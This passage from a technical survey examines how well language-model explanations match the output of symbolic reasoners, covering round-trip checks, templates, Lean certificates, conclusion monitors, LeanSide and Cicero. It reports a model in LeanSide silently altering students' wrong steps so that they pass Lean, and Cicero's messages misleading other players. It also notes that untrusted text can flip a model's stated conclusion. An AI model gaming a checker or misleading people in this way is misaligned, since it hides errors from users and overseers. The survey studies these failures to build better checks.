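*FOL-Proof* does not use a return model. Clark and Katz use a large grammar of English, written by linguists, to find the possible readings of a sentence. Ordinary code turns each reading into a formula, and the solver checks whether it is equivalent to the formula under test. If any reading is equivalent, the program certifies the formula under test. If the program has searched all the readings it can handle and none is equivalent, it rejects the formula. Otherwise it abstains.

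Clark and Katz built this program to check a model's formula against a person's sentence, but the comparison would work equally well with the reasoner's formula and a model's sentence. The program made no errors on the 2,000 long pairs that the judges had failed on. On 3,000 formulas that the small models had written, its verdict differed from the reference ten times, each time on an ambiguous sentence.

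Ambiguity matters more for renderings. The program certified a formula for "As are not B" that means only that some As aren't B, although most people would take it to mean that none are. This is tolerable if the program only has to check whether a formula is one possible meaning of a sentence. But an explanation has to convey the right meaning to its reader, so a checker for renderings should also flag a sentence if another likely reading conflicts with the derivation.

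The bigger limitation is coverage. When Clark and Katz required a certificate for every premise and query in a problem, every answer the system gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The grammar-based method handles only a restricted kind of English. Its default settings exclude many relative clauses and pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, and each new subject needs its own settings.

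Llama 2's phrase "As the percentage exceeds 0.5" refers back to an earlier sentence, so the checking program would probably abstain. The program would work better on the template text, but that text needs checking least.

### What-if questions

Someone who understands why A controls C should be able to predict what would change that. A checker can use this to test the text without any formalisation. The checker gives a person or a second model only the text and asks what would happen if some fact were different. The checker then changes the same fact in the data, reruns the reasoner and compares the answers.

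For the company-control example, a reader could be asked whether A would still control C with only 45% of B. The reasoner's answer is no. Readers of Llama 2's rewrite have to guess, because they learn that a 56% stake gives A control of B but not how large a stake A needs. The answer is clear from the shorter alternative, which describes 56% as "more than half, so A controls B". Unlike a count of units, this question reveals the important omission, the threshold for control, and the result doesn't depend on whether the text includes the bookkeeping.

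Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use a similar method for formal mathematics. Their program generates test statements from a sentence in ordinary language and predicts how each should relate logically to a correct formalisation. It then uses a proof assistant to determine how each relates to the actual formula. As Clark and Katz point out, a method like this provides assurance only about the statements it tests. The same is true of what-if questions, so a text that passes every question tried could still fail another.

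A second model is a convenient test reader but a poor substitute for an uninformed one. It probably knows that control usually requires a majority, so it could correctly answer the question about a 45% stake from Llama 2's rewrite, or from no text at all. Asking every question once without the text shows which ones are useless for this reason. Another option is to change the rule for the test, for example to a threshold of 0.6, and generate a new explanation. The model's general knowledge would then lead it to the wrong answer for a 55% stake, and only the explanation could correct it. Human readers are better for this test, but they cost more and have background knowledge too.

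### How many flagged texts are really wrong?

Even a fairly good check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system writes 1,000 explanations, of which 50 are unfaithful, and a check flags 80% of the unfaithful ones and 10% of the faithful ones. The check then flags 40 unfaithful explanations and 95 faithful ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
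| Faithful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged texts, or 30%, are wrong. The check is still worthwhile because it reduces the share of bad texts among those that go out from 5% to about 1.2%. But somebody has to read all 135, and a reviewer who finds that most alarms are false may start approving flagged texts without checking them carefully.

As translators improve, a smaller share of the flagged texts is actually unfaithful. If only five of the 1,000 texts were unfaithful, the same check would flag about 104, of which four would be unfaithful. Checking step by step also produces more false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag about 88% of faithful texts with 20 steps.

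A lenient check instead passes too many bad texts. At the rates Clark and Katz measured for Qwen on long sentences, a judge would flag only 36 of the 1,000 texts. It would catch 25 of the 50 bad texts and wrongly flag 11 good ones.

Combining checks helps only if they fail on different texts. Requiring a text to pass two strict checks can rule out almost every text, including correct ones. When Clark and Katz required both a successful round trip and two-way entailment, a majority vote of the small models accepted one of the 1,000 correct long formulas. A quick match of names and numbers followed by what-if questions seems more promising, since the first catches slips in the details and the second catches missing conditions. None of these experiments tested that combination.

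### What none of these checks can see

"A owns just 56% of B" states the same fact as "A owns 56% of B", but it suggests that A's control is fragile. The formal language has no symbol for "just", so translating the sentence back drops the word and the prover finds a perfect match. A judge might notice the word, but couldn't tell from the derivation whether the suggestion is fair.

Poor emphasis doesn't lower either fraction. In the drone example, a message could mention the damaged rotor after three sentences about warning levels and still score perfectly on both, even though a pilot might stop reading before reaching it.

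Omissions are harder still to check, because one reader may need a detail that another can do without, as with the EGTech trade. An analyst listing corporate groups loses nothing when Llama 2 leaves out the threshold for B, but a finance director at A who plans to sell 7% of B's shares needs it, because the sale could end A's control of both companies. A check that uses only the derivation and the text has to give the same score for both readers.

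## What can be guaranteed by design?

Checks on a finished text always miss some errors. A developer can instead build the system so that certain errors can't happen. For example, a program that reads only the derivation and contains no language model can't add outside knowledge. However, such systems answer fewer questions, produce less fluent text or need more upkeep. They also tend to guarantee less than they first seem to.

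### Printing the reasoner's own record

The strictest design keeps the language model out of the rendering. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system that solves mathematics problems this way. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, only formalises the question by rewriting it in a short fixed format. Code written for that type of problem, called a handler, then works out the answer.

One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The model names the problem type and adds `n=7 k=3`. The handler counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people, because rotations count as the same arrangement. Pierre, Rosa and Thomas must each take a different one of the four gaps between those people, which they can do in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. The answer is 6 × 24 = 144.

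The handler returns the answer and an ordered list of steps. Each step contains the action, the identity or operation that justifies it, and the result. A separate program turns the list into sentences. It never receives the question and has no model, so it can't add a step. If the handler only applied a formula, the explanation is one line. Moxia correctly answered 4,780 of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gave an explanation for 4,770 of them. For seven of the other ten, the handler's code could not produce a derivation, and Moxia displays a notice that no explanation is available.

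This ensures that every claim in the text is supported by the list of steps, but the list itself can be wrong. Bruno designed the code that produces the list so that adding it to a handler can't change the handler's answers. A handler could therefore compute the right number and record a wrong reason for it, and the rendering would repeat that reason every time. Before each release, Bruno runs a test that changes the numbers in a problem and requires the answer to change accordingly, but this tests the answers more than the reasons.

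The main drawback is limited coverage. Moxia has 5,741 routes, each with its own handler, and most handle a single form of problem. Bruno calls it "a catalogue more than an engine". Thirteen routes are more general, and they supply 14.5% of the correct answers overall but only 5% at the hardest level. Of the 5,000 test problems, Moxia answered 95.6% correctly, declined the other 220, and gave no wrong answers. Bruno could see these problems while building the routes, so the figures measure how much of the benchmark the routes cover and are weak evidence of how Moxia would do on new problems.

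On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that the routes were not built for, Moxia answered 1,100 of 1,319 questions and got 171 of those wrong. Bruno attributes such errors to the language model, which can turn a word problem into plausible but wrong equations that the code then solves correctly. The reader would then presumably get a faithful explanation of how the code solved the wrong equations.

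A handler can also give a wrong answer when the model has passed it the right condition. In one case, the condition was rolling more than 4 with a fair die. The handler had no code for "greater than", so it counted no matching outcomes and gave the probability as 0 instead of 1/3. Handlers now have to decline any condition they don't recognise. Bruno treats declining as a normal result, and the design depends on this because a system that must always answer will sometimes have to guess.

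### Preparing a template for every pattern

A derivation in a rule engine can be of any length, so nobody can write text for every derivation in advance. Colombo and Ceri's method analyses the rules before any data arrive to find a finite set of reasoning patterns, then assembles every explanation from text for those patterns. They guarantee that the resulting explanations are correct and complete.

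The company-control rules show how a finite set can be enough. The three patterns in this table are illustrative and do not come from Colombo and Ceri.

| Pattern | Template |
|---|---|
| x owns a majority of y | "x owns s of y, which is more than half, so x controls y." |
| x controls z, and z owns a majority of y | "z owns s of y, which is more than half, so x controls y through z." |
| Several holdings add up to a majority | "Among x and the companies it controls, z₁ owns s₁ of y, z₂ owns s₂, and so on. The total, t, is more than half, so x controls y." |

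Whenever a template relies on x controlling another company, the code first explains how x controls it. For A and C, it uses the first template and then the second: "A owns 0.56 of B, which is more than half, so A controls B. B owns 0.62 of C, which is more than half, so A controls C through B." Every derivation of control breaks down into these patterns, and every template includes the threshold and a slot for each shareholding. The resulting text therefore can't leave out a shareholding or the comparison with one half. Llama 2 left out that comparison for B.

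The templates leave out bookkeeping, such as the statement that A controls 0.56 of B "via B", but a person can review that omission once, when writing the template. A model that rewrites each explanation may leave out different details each time.

Colombo and Ceri applied their method to financial rules from the Bank of Italy. They warn that model-written explanations may leave out critical information, and GPT-4o's explanations of study plans did leave out reasons. Their method also keeps the data private, because the shareholdings don't have to be sent to an outside server. Baldazzi and colleagues were also concerned about privacy, so they ran Llama 2 on the organisation's own servers.

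A complete text gets longer as the derivation does. With these templates, explaining a chain of control through 20 companies takes at least 20 sentences. Even partial improvements in completeness add length. When Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the links between reasons, its study-plan explanations became more complete but also 32% longer, by about 20 words on average. A text that is guaranteed to leave nothing out can't be the kind of summary that readers of long derivations need most.

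Upkeep is the other common objection. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) points out that experts have to create templates for each new domain, and Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li argue that predefined templates don't scale to the thousands of rules that programs extract from large knowledge graphs. This matters less for a bank, which has fewer rules, all written by people. Still, a new rule can create new patterns. For instance, if shareholders could transfer votes by agreement, none of the three templates would mention the agreement. The analysis could find the new patterns automatically, but somebody would have to check their wording.

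### Letting a model suggest wordings in advance

A language model can help with this work without writing anything that the user reads. In *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems*, Simonazzi and Dal Palù have models propose wording rules for a program that describes data. People review the proposals, and Prolog applies the approved rules. The program records each rule it uses, so a developer can trace any sentence back to the rules that produced it.

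The models work in three stages. For expressions of time, the first model writes examples, such as "I have been studying English for five years" and "They have been living in this city since 2010". The second infers that "for" goes with a duration and "since" with a starting point. The third turns this rule into Prolog code. Running the models costs two to three euro cents per task.

Some rules change more than a preposition. For "The first series is greater than the second series", the models generated a rule that can also produce "The first series surpasses the second series", or swap the sides and say that the second is less than the first. In Simonazzi and Dal Palù's printed code, swapping the sides also swaps "greater" and "less" but leaves any other comparison unchanged. This is right for "equal to", but unless another part of the program excludes comparisons like "older than", it would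 turn "A is older than B" into "B is older than A". Moxia's handler had the same kind of error with the die, when it applied a default to a case that its code didn't cover.

Simonazzi and Dal Palù acknowledge that some proposed rules are inconsistent or too general, and rely on human review to remove them. They report that the method saves manual work, but they don't measure how long the review takes or how many bad rules get past it. Reviewing rules one at a time may also miss problems that arise when several rules apply to the same sentence, and rules can trigger each other in a loop. The design therefore guarantees that every sentence comes from approved rules, but not that those rules preserve the meaning.

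Ranta sets a stricter condition for Informath, his system for putting formal mathematics into words:

`NLG(t) ⊆ { t′ : semantics(t′) = t }`

Here `t` is a formal statement in a simple core language, `NLG(t)` is the set of wordings the program generates for it, and `semantics` is code that translates a wording back into the core language. Every wording must translate back to exactly the statement it came from. This round trip uses no language model and would catch the swapped comparison, because "B is older than A" doesn't translate back to the statement that A is older than B.

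The condition can't catch a mistake in the vocabulary, though. Informath takes its phrases from a table with entries such as `Div : "#1 divides #2"`, where the numbers stand for the first and second argument. If someone swapped the numbers, the program would print "6 divides 3" for a statement that 3 divides 6. The table would still pass Informath's automatic check, which compares only the number and types of the arguments. The round trip would succeed too, because both directions use the same table. A person has to check each entry, but only once.

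### Printing the conclusion with code

Developers who want a language model to write the explanation can still have code print the conclusion. Huang and Deng analyse this option with a formal model of the whole process:

`question q → formula φ → verdict v with certificate c → checked verdict v → text a`

A function called `ρ` (rho) converts the solver's verdict into an answer to the user's question. It is needed because solvers often prove a claim by looking for a counterexample, so the verdict and the answer can sound like opposites. Suppose the user asks whether it is true that no valid study plan has Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. The solver looks for a valid plan that does. If there is none, the verdict is "unsatisfiable", and `ρ` converts it to "yes, that is true".

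A text may restate the verdict and also draw a conclusion from it, and a model can get either one wrong. Huang and Deng compare three monitors, which are programs that check the text before it reaches the user:

- The verdict monitor compares the verdict restated in the text with the real one.
- The consistency monitor compares the conclusion with the verdict restated in the text.
- The conclusion monitor compares the conclusion with `ρ(v)`, the answer that follows from the real verdict.

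The table applies them to three possible texts about the study plan, when the real verdict is "unsatisfiable".

| Text | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so no valid plan has the course in semester 4." | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Unsatisfiable, so a valid plan can have the course in semester 4." | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| "Satisfiable, so a valid plan can have the course in semester 4." | Flags | Passes | Flags |

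Huang and Deng prove that only the conclusion monitor catches every reversed conclusion without flagging correct ones. The verdict monitor doesn't read the conclusion, so it can't distinguish the first two texts. The consistency monitor doesn't read the real verdict, so it can't distinguish the third text from a correct report about a satisfiable formula. Running both monitors would catch both wrong texts, but together they would read the real verdict and the conclusion, as the theorem requires. The theorem covers only conclusions, so the conclusion monitor would pass a text that misstated the verdict but reached the right conclusion.

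The conclusion monitor has to compute `ρ(v)`, the correct conclusion, to do its job. A program can therefore catch every reversal if and only if it can print the correct conclusion itself. Huang and Deng recommend having the program print the conclusion.

In practice, printing the conclusion with code is also easier than monitoring what the model writes, because the code doesn't have to read any prose. In the experiments, the models answered in two fixed lines, so ordinary code could read the conclusion. If a model answers in free prose, finding the conclusion might take another language model, which could misread it.

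Without interference, the models rarely needed this protection. Four of the five open models always passed the verdict on correctly, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed 4 of 240. All five were small, and current models would probably do at least as well. However, the formulas were random and had no subject matter, so nothing the models had learned favored a particular answer. Models might report a verdict less reliably when it contradicts what they have learned about companies or medicine. Untrusted text near the verdict can also make a model state the opposite conclusion, and warnings in the prompt reduce this risk but don't remove it.

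For company control, code could print "A controls C: yes", the two shareholdings and the threshold, and the model would write only the sentences connecting them. Those sentences could still contradict the printed lines, and although an attentive reader could spot the contradiction, someone who reads only the prose could not.

This design also needs a conclusion that code can compute. When the campus assistant's reasoner returned only "quiet" and "wifi", code would have had no answer to print. A "why" question raises a similar problem because its answer is the derivation, and `ρ` converts only the verdict.

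### What does a certificate cover?

Huang and Deng's argument assumes that the verdict is right, which a certificate can establish. Take the formula `(x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y`, which requires at least one of x and y to be true and both to be false. A checker can confirm the verdict "unsatisfiable" by trying all four combinations of true and false. If a formula is satisfiable, the certificate can be a single combination that works, and the checker only has to substitute it into the formula. Huang and Deng used formulas with 8 or 10 variables, so their checker never had to try more than 1,024 combinations. For larger formulas, the certificate can be a proof that a program checks line by line.

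In each case, the checker would accept the same certificate whether the explanation beside it was right or wrong.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof to confirm that a formal theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. Moxia writes a Lean theorem for many of its answers, using the same data as the handler. On the MATH test problems, 3,142 of the 4,780 correct answers have a theorem, and the kernel accepts them all. Nearly all the other answers have none by design, often because the only accurate theorem the code could write would prove less than the question requires.

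Every theorem had passed when Bruno tested the code on sample problems. But when he built theorems for the answers Moxia actually gave, seven failed at first. Three had proofs that didn't work for those particular numbers, and the software couldn't handle two others. The remaining two were false, though the answers beside them were correct. One was missing a coefficient, and the other used a vector from the wrong place in the problem. So an answer and a theorem can disagree even when code produces both from the same data.

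Lean rejected those two theorems because they were false, but it would accept a misstatement that happened to be true. If the problem was to solve 3x = 0 and the code dropped the 3, the theorem would be that the solution of x = 0 is 0, which is true but answers a different problem. As Bruno points out, the theorem also assumes that the model read the question correctly.

Moxia's prose explanation has no certificate. Separate code produces it from the handler's steps, and the kernel never checks it. A page that shows the answer, the explanation and a note that Lean has accepted the theorem could easily make readers think Lean has checked the explanation as well.

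### Putting Lean proofs into prose

Several of the mathematical proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 come as both a prose paper and a Lean file that Lean's kernel has accepted. This shows that the formal theorem holds, but the paper could still contain a faulty argument or state a different theorem. Reading the Lean file would reveal a difference between the theorems, but many mathematicians don't read Lean.

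Ranta wants ordinary code to translate such files, so that people can see exactly what a system has proved. One of his examples is a Lean statement about two integers, with the condition `odd a /\ odd c` and the conclusion `forall b : Int, even (a * b + b * c)`. Informath turns it into three short sentences, which introduce a and c as integers, assume that both are odd, and conclude that "ab + bc is even for all integers b". The sentences contain every condition in the formal statement, and a mathematician can compare them with the intended theorem without knowing Lean. The reader also has to know how the file defines "odd" and "even", since an unusual definition would change what the theorem means. Informath can translate definitions too.

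Ranta aims to cover everything that can be written in Dedukti, the common formal language into which other programs convert Lean files. Complete coverage sometimes produces clumsy phrases, such as "the set of proofs that" followed by a statement. The conversion to Dedukti can also add a lot of technical detail. In a project to translate a book on homotopy type theory, automatic conversion from Agda, another proof language, produced such complex code that the author did the conversion by hand. Ranta says that text from converted Lean files is not yet as fluent as text from files written directly in Dedukti. A long Lean proof written by an AI system would probably be hard to translate fluently.

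Informath's treatment of proofs is largely unfinished. Its basic rule gives the conclusion of each step and the theorem that justifies it, which covers everything but can be very long. Making a proof readable requires choosing which steps to leave out and how to order the rest, and Ranta hasn't yet solved this problem.

Hattori and colleagues use a language model for that job. Besides the proofs they scored, they applied the method to proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, including some with no prose version to compare with. Their text is more readable than a list of every step, but it comes with no guarantee.

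A guarantee matters more for the theorem than for the proof. If the prose version of a theorem omits a condition, the reader will believe something that nobody has proved. Omitting a step from the proof may leave the reader misunderstanding why the theorem holds, but the kernel has already confirmed that it does. Theorems are also much shorter than proofs, so the length of a complete rendering is less of a problem. It would be sensible to have code write out the theorem and its definitions, and a language model write the proof in prose. This would help much less with company control, because an analyst who asks why A controls C wants the reasons, which the model would write.

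## Which component makes the decision?

A reasoner can correctly derive an answer that another component has already determined. Suppose a bank has a language model read company filings and record who owns what. According to one filing, A holds 56% of B's shares, all of them non-voting. The control rules assume one vote per share and have no predicate for voting rights, so the model writes `Owns(A, B, 0.56)`. The reasoner derives that A controls B and, through B, that A controls C. Every step follows from the rules, and a faithful rendering of the derivation would repeat them all. But A's shares give it no votes at B, and the error occurred when the model recorded the shareholding.

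A valid derivation guarantees only the reasoning, not the formalisation before it or the rendering after it. The reasoning also leaves the least room for choice, because two correct reasoners with the same rules, facts and query will normally return the same verdict. The donkey program is an exception because it has two solutions, and the result depends on which one the solver returns. So a reasonable test of whether a component decides a case is whether the answer would change if that component had done its job in another plausible way. Several components can meet this test at once. In the example, the answer depends both on how the model recorded the filing and on the people who left voting rights out of the rules.

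### Choosing the predicates and facts

The list of predicates limits what a reasoner can take into account. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes writing this list a separate step. The language models first name the predicates a problem needs, then use them to turn each sentence into a formula. A theorem prover then labels the problem's conclusion true, false or uncertain.

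Some translation errors break the rules of the formal language. A model may leave out a bracket, or write `Sees(Tiger, Mouse)` in one formula and `Sees(Mouse)` in another. The prover rejects such formulas, so they don't produce wrong answers. But a formula with the wrong predicate, or with "some" where the sentence has "all", is grammatical, and the prover accepts it as it would a correct one. Thatikonda and colleagues point out that standard parsers and provers can't detect these errors automatically, and use the accuracy of the final answers as an indirect measure.

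The table gives their results for one model, Qwen3-4B, on four sets of logic problems. They had trained it on translations from the first two sets. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Problem set | Formulas ran | Answer was right | Right answers among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 96.5% | 94.2% | 98% |
| FOLIO | 58.1% | 38.4% | 66% |
| ProntoQA | 80.6% | 64.4% | 80% |
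| ProverQA | 70.4% | 43.0% | 61% |

On FOLIO, about a third of the problems that ran got a wrong answer, and the prover raised no errors on them. Formulas with the wrong meaning are probably more common than that, because there are only three labels and a wrong formula can lead to the right one by luck.

Training the models on translations didn't always help with these errors. For another model, Gemma-3-4B, the share of FOLIO problems that ran rose from 58% to 70%, but the share of right answers among those that ran rose only from 57% to 58%. On this set, training mostly removed errors that the prover would have reported anyway. All the models in the study have 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the rates themselves are weak evidence about the best current models.

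### Silent corrections in LeanSide

Better evidence about formalisation in actual use comes from a linear algebra course at the University of California, Berkeley. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks proofs students write in ordinary language. A language model splits the proof into single claims and writes each one as a Lean statement. Another model searches for a proof of each statement, and Lean checks what that model finds. The system also translates each Lean statement back into words, so that students can see how it interpreted their claims. Claims that Lean has verified get a green mark, and the others get a yellow mark with an error message.

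Experts reviewed all 137 proofs from 23 study sessions and judged whether the Lean version of each step preserved what the student had written.

| Student's step | Number | Formalised unfaithfully |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

The error rate was only 2% on correct steps, but it was about ten times as high on the incorrect steps that a checker exists to catch. The difference arises because Lean rejects any statement that makes no mathematical sense, such as a product of matrices whose sizes don't fit. The program then returns the error message to the model and asks for new versions until Lean accepts one. For example, if `x` and `y` are both columns of n numbers, the product `xy` is undefined, but `xᵀy` (with `x` turned on its side) is an ordinary number. If a student mistakenly leaves out the `ᵀ`, the easiest way for the model to get the statement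 past Lean is to put it in. Lean may then prove the corrected claim, in which case the student's wrong step is marked as correct.

This happened in 12 cases, although the prompt told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. Lean's proof was valid each time, but it proved something the student hadn't written. In most of the other unfaithful cases, the model had turned a vague or trivial step into a stronger claim.

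The students noticed most of these changes. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 revisions they found their own slip because the system's version looked different from theirs. They overlooked the change in three cases, usually because the step had a green mark and they went to the steps with error messages first. All three led to wasted revisions. These students had a big advantage over most users because they had written the original and knew what they meant. An analyst who reads an explanation of facts that a model took from 200 filings has no original version of their own to compare it with.

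Green and yellow marks also come from different components. A green mark means that Lean has accepted a proof. A yellow mark usually means that the language model failed to find a proof, not that Lean has disproved the claim. The system gave a yellow mark to 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had formalised faithfully, and it reported an error in 11 of the 56 entirely correct proofs. When one student submitted the same unfinished proof twice, the system first returned a confusing error about a "conjugate transpose" and then a useful hint about the next step. Since the proof was the same, the difference must have come from the model's search.

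Even the green marks depend on choices that Lean doesn't make. A model first sorts each sentence into assertions, which need a proof, and declarations, which don't. One student's false step passed because the model had classed it as a repetition of something already known. Another student's step was correct, but the model had proved it circularly, using the proof's final conclusion. Lean accepted a third student's step only because both sides came out as zero, which wasn't the student's reason. The second and third students learned this from comments in the Lean code, which most participants said they got nothing from.

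Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce the number of correct steps that the system rejects, but to improve faithfulness only slightly. That may be too pessimistic, since they chose fast models to keep waiting times short. But any model would still be under pressure to produce something that Lean accepts. As a simple precaution, the system could log every change the model makes after an error message and show the student both the first and last versions.

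### Logic that consults a model for facts

A language model can also supply the facts while the derivation is under way. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, extend a design they first published in 2025. When their reasoner needs to know whether a basic statement is true, it sends the statement to a language model with two separate requests. One asks the model to verify the statement, and the other asks it to refute it. The two replies together give one of four main results:

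| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supported |
| No | Yes | Refuted |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory |
| No | No | Unknown |

Each request also has a third value, for replies that don't fit the required form, so nine combinations are possible. In one example, the model can neither verify nor refute the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. The result is "unknown", which a single yes-or-no question would have hidden.

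In classical logic, anything can be derived from a single contradiction, so a model whose answers contradict each other would be useless as a source. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction affects only the statements connected with it. They prove that the reasoner stays sound and complete when it queries the model. In logic, "sound" means that every conclusion the reasoner derives follows, and "complete" means that it can derive everything that follows. These meanings differ from those of a sound and complete rendering.

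But the conclusions follow from whatever the model replied. Suppose a rule states that a drug is an option if it lowers blood pressure and is safe in asthma, and the model wrongly confirms that a blood pressure drug is safe in asthma. The reasoner will then soundly derive that a patient with asthma can take it. The theorem is correct and useful, but a reader who sees "sound and complete" next to a recommendation could easily take it as a guarantee about the drug. The program stores the model's first result for each statement and reuses it so that the reply can't change halfway through a derivation, but this also stores wrong replies.

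The model can also be the more reliable of the two components. Allen and colleagues tested the method on 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which the reasoner inferred another 712. The method found 92 contradictions that pointed to medically significant errors, such as inferences that opioids are not addictive or that beta-blockers are safe in asthma. In these cases the rules or the entered facts had led to a dangerous conclusion, which the model's general knowledge exposed. A model's contribution to the facts is therefore not a flaw in itself.

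The problem arises when the text doesn't show where the facts came from. A developer can easily fix this in code, because the program can record which facts came from the model. A template could print "according to the hospital's database" after one fact and "according to a language model" after another. A translator that rewrites the text might well drop these labels, so the developer should treat them as a required part of a complete rendering.

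### Graph paths that do not justify the prediction

A path through a knowledge graph is a derivation when a rule justifies every step, as in the company-control example. Many systems that predict missing or future links have no such rules, and their paths look much like derivations but show only that two things are connected.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark from graphs of dated facts. Each question gives two entities, a relation and a date, and the answer is "yes", "no" or "unsure". To explain a "yes", a program starts from an event that did happen and searches the preceding period for chains of one or two facts that connect the same two entities. It then fills in a template that consists of "We predict that", the event, "Here are the reasoning steps", and the chains.

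Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these chains can't adequately justify the event, and that the template text often lacks logical consistency. They therefore have GPT-4o write a better explanation from the question and the chains. Suppose the event is a minister's visit to another country, and the only chain is that the two governments criticised each other a month earlier. GPT-4o has to turn this into a reason for the visit, so it might write that the criticism created a need for talks. It is also plausible that criticism makes a visit less likely, and the graph supports neither claim.

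Jiang and colleagues make each "unsure" question by taking a question whose answer is "yes" and replacing its relation with an unrelated one. They keep the same kind of chains between the same two entities, so very similar evidence is labelled "yes" in one case and "unsure" in the other. The difference is reasonable, since a history of trade talks may bear on a trade agreement and not on a military exercise, but the graph contains no rule for that distinction. They set the label when they built the question, and GPT-4o then explained it.

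The benchmark has more than 60,000 training examples of this kind. Jiang and colleagues filtered out invalid answers and had people evaluate the data's quality. But they score a model's explanations by how closely the wording resembles GPT-4o's, so a model can do well by learning to write similar justifications.

GETER condenses the graph into a numerical input for a language model, which uses it as evidence to produce the prediction and the explanation together. If a product displayed the graph path next to the answer, most users would probably assume that the graph had made the prediction.

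### Decision models that return no text

In September 2026 a company called TypeSafe AI released Jev, a new type of model that reads text like an ordinary language model but returns only numbers, with no reasons. A developer can ask it whether a statement is true, which option on a list fits best, or where something falls on a scale. In October, OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a similar service, up to ten times as fast as the same model through OpenAI's usual interface. Google followed in November with a service that, according to *The Gemini Decisions API Scores Options Instead of Writing Text* (2026), uses a new model made for choosing among fixed options.

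The output is very short. In an example from Willison's *Release* (2026), the OpenAI service was asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. It returned a probability of 0.0 and two labels, for the question's type and name.

Jev's founder promotes this as a safety feature, writing in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that the model "can't hallucinate". This is true only in the sense that the model can't write free text or return a value of the wrong type. It can still give a high probability to something false. Almeida also reports that the probabilities are calibrated, so answers with higher confidence are right more often. Calibration helps a developer decide when to rely on the model, but it doesn't explain any particular answer.

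Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, sees this as a step back towards black boxes. If Jev marks an email as spam, nobody can tell which part of the email was responsible. When he had it rate every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on whether it was a "good city", Cupertino came top and East Palo Alto came bottom. Such ratings could hide all kinds of bias, and Willison hopes nobody will use the model to rank job applicants.

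Suppose a developer now adds a translator to explain to people why their emails were blocked. The translator receives the email and the result, "spam, 0.93". It might write that the email was blocked because of its urgent tone and shortened links. Both may well be in the email, but the result doesn't show whether either affected the decision, so the translator has made up the reason, though it might be correct.

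Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, notes that these models leave no decision traces or logs, whereas ordinary language models often include their reasoning in their text. That written reasoning often omits what changed the model's answer, however, so the difference is smaller than it seems.

The developer can recover part of the explanation by splitting the question. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* recommends asking about one thing at a time and combining the results in ordinary code. For a startup pitch, for instance, a developer would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation. Suppose the scores are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the developer's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a pitch needs at least 0.6 to pass:

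`0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.35 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.65`

This calculation is a small derivation that a text can retell faithfully. It shows that the pitch passed mainly because of its market, and that a market score of 0.5 would have lowered the total to 0.55, causing the pitch to fail. It doesn't show why the market scored 0.7. The developer's weights and the model's scores determined the result, and the code only calculated the total from them.

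Experiments can also reveal reasons for the scores. If the developer deletes the links from the email and the score falls from 0.93 to 0.40, the links affected that email's score. Willison points out that hundreds or thousands of such trials cost a few cents with Jev. A translator given these results could report them truthfully. But somebody has to think of the right thing to delete, so these experiments won't reveal a bias that nobody suspects.

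### Cicero's plans and messages

In the systems described so far, the text comes after the decision and can't affect it, but in Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022 for the board game Diplomacy, it can. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero's planner chose the moves, and a language model wrote the messages to the other players.

In Diplomacy, the language model's wording can help decide the game even when a planner chooses the moves, because messages influence what other players do. If a well-worded promise persuades England to leave a border undefended, an attack there becomes a better move than it was before.

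The separation also makes it hard to assign responsibility for a broken promise. Suppose the current plan leaves England alone, and the language model tells England's player so. The planner then calculates that an attack would work better and changes the plan. The message was accurate when it was sent, and the planner wrote no messages, but the system as a whole has misled England's player. Checking each message against the plan when it is sent wouldn't prevent this. The system would also have to compare old messages with each new plan and correct the ones that no longer hold.

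Explanations can also influence decisions in less dramatic settings. If a study planner's explanation emphasizes the rule about autumn courses but omits an equally important prerequisite, the student may change the wrong request, and the solver will compute the next plan from the changed request. Over a long conversation, the choice of what to mention could affect the final plan as much as the solver does.

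### Tests that locate the decision

To find out which component makes the decision, a developer can change one thing at a time and see whether the answer changes. The company-control example shows how this works and how easily such a test can mislead.

Suppose B's share of C falls from 0.62 to 0.42. The developer changes that fact and runs the reasoner again:

| Step | From | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
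| 1 | `Owns(A, B, 0.56)` | 1 | `ControlledShares(A, B, B, 0.56)` |
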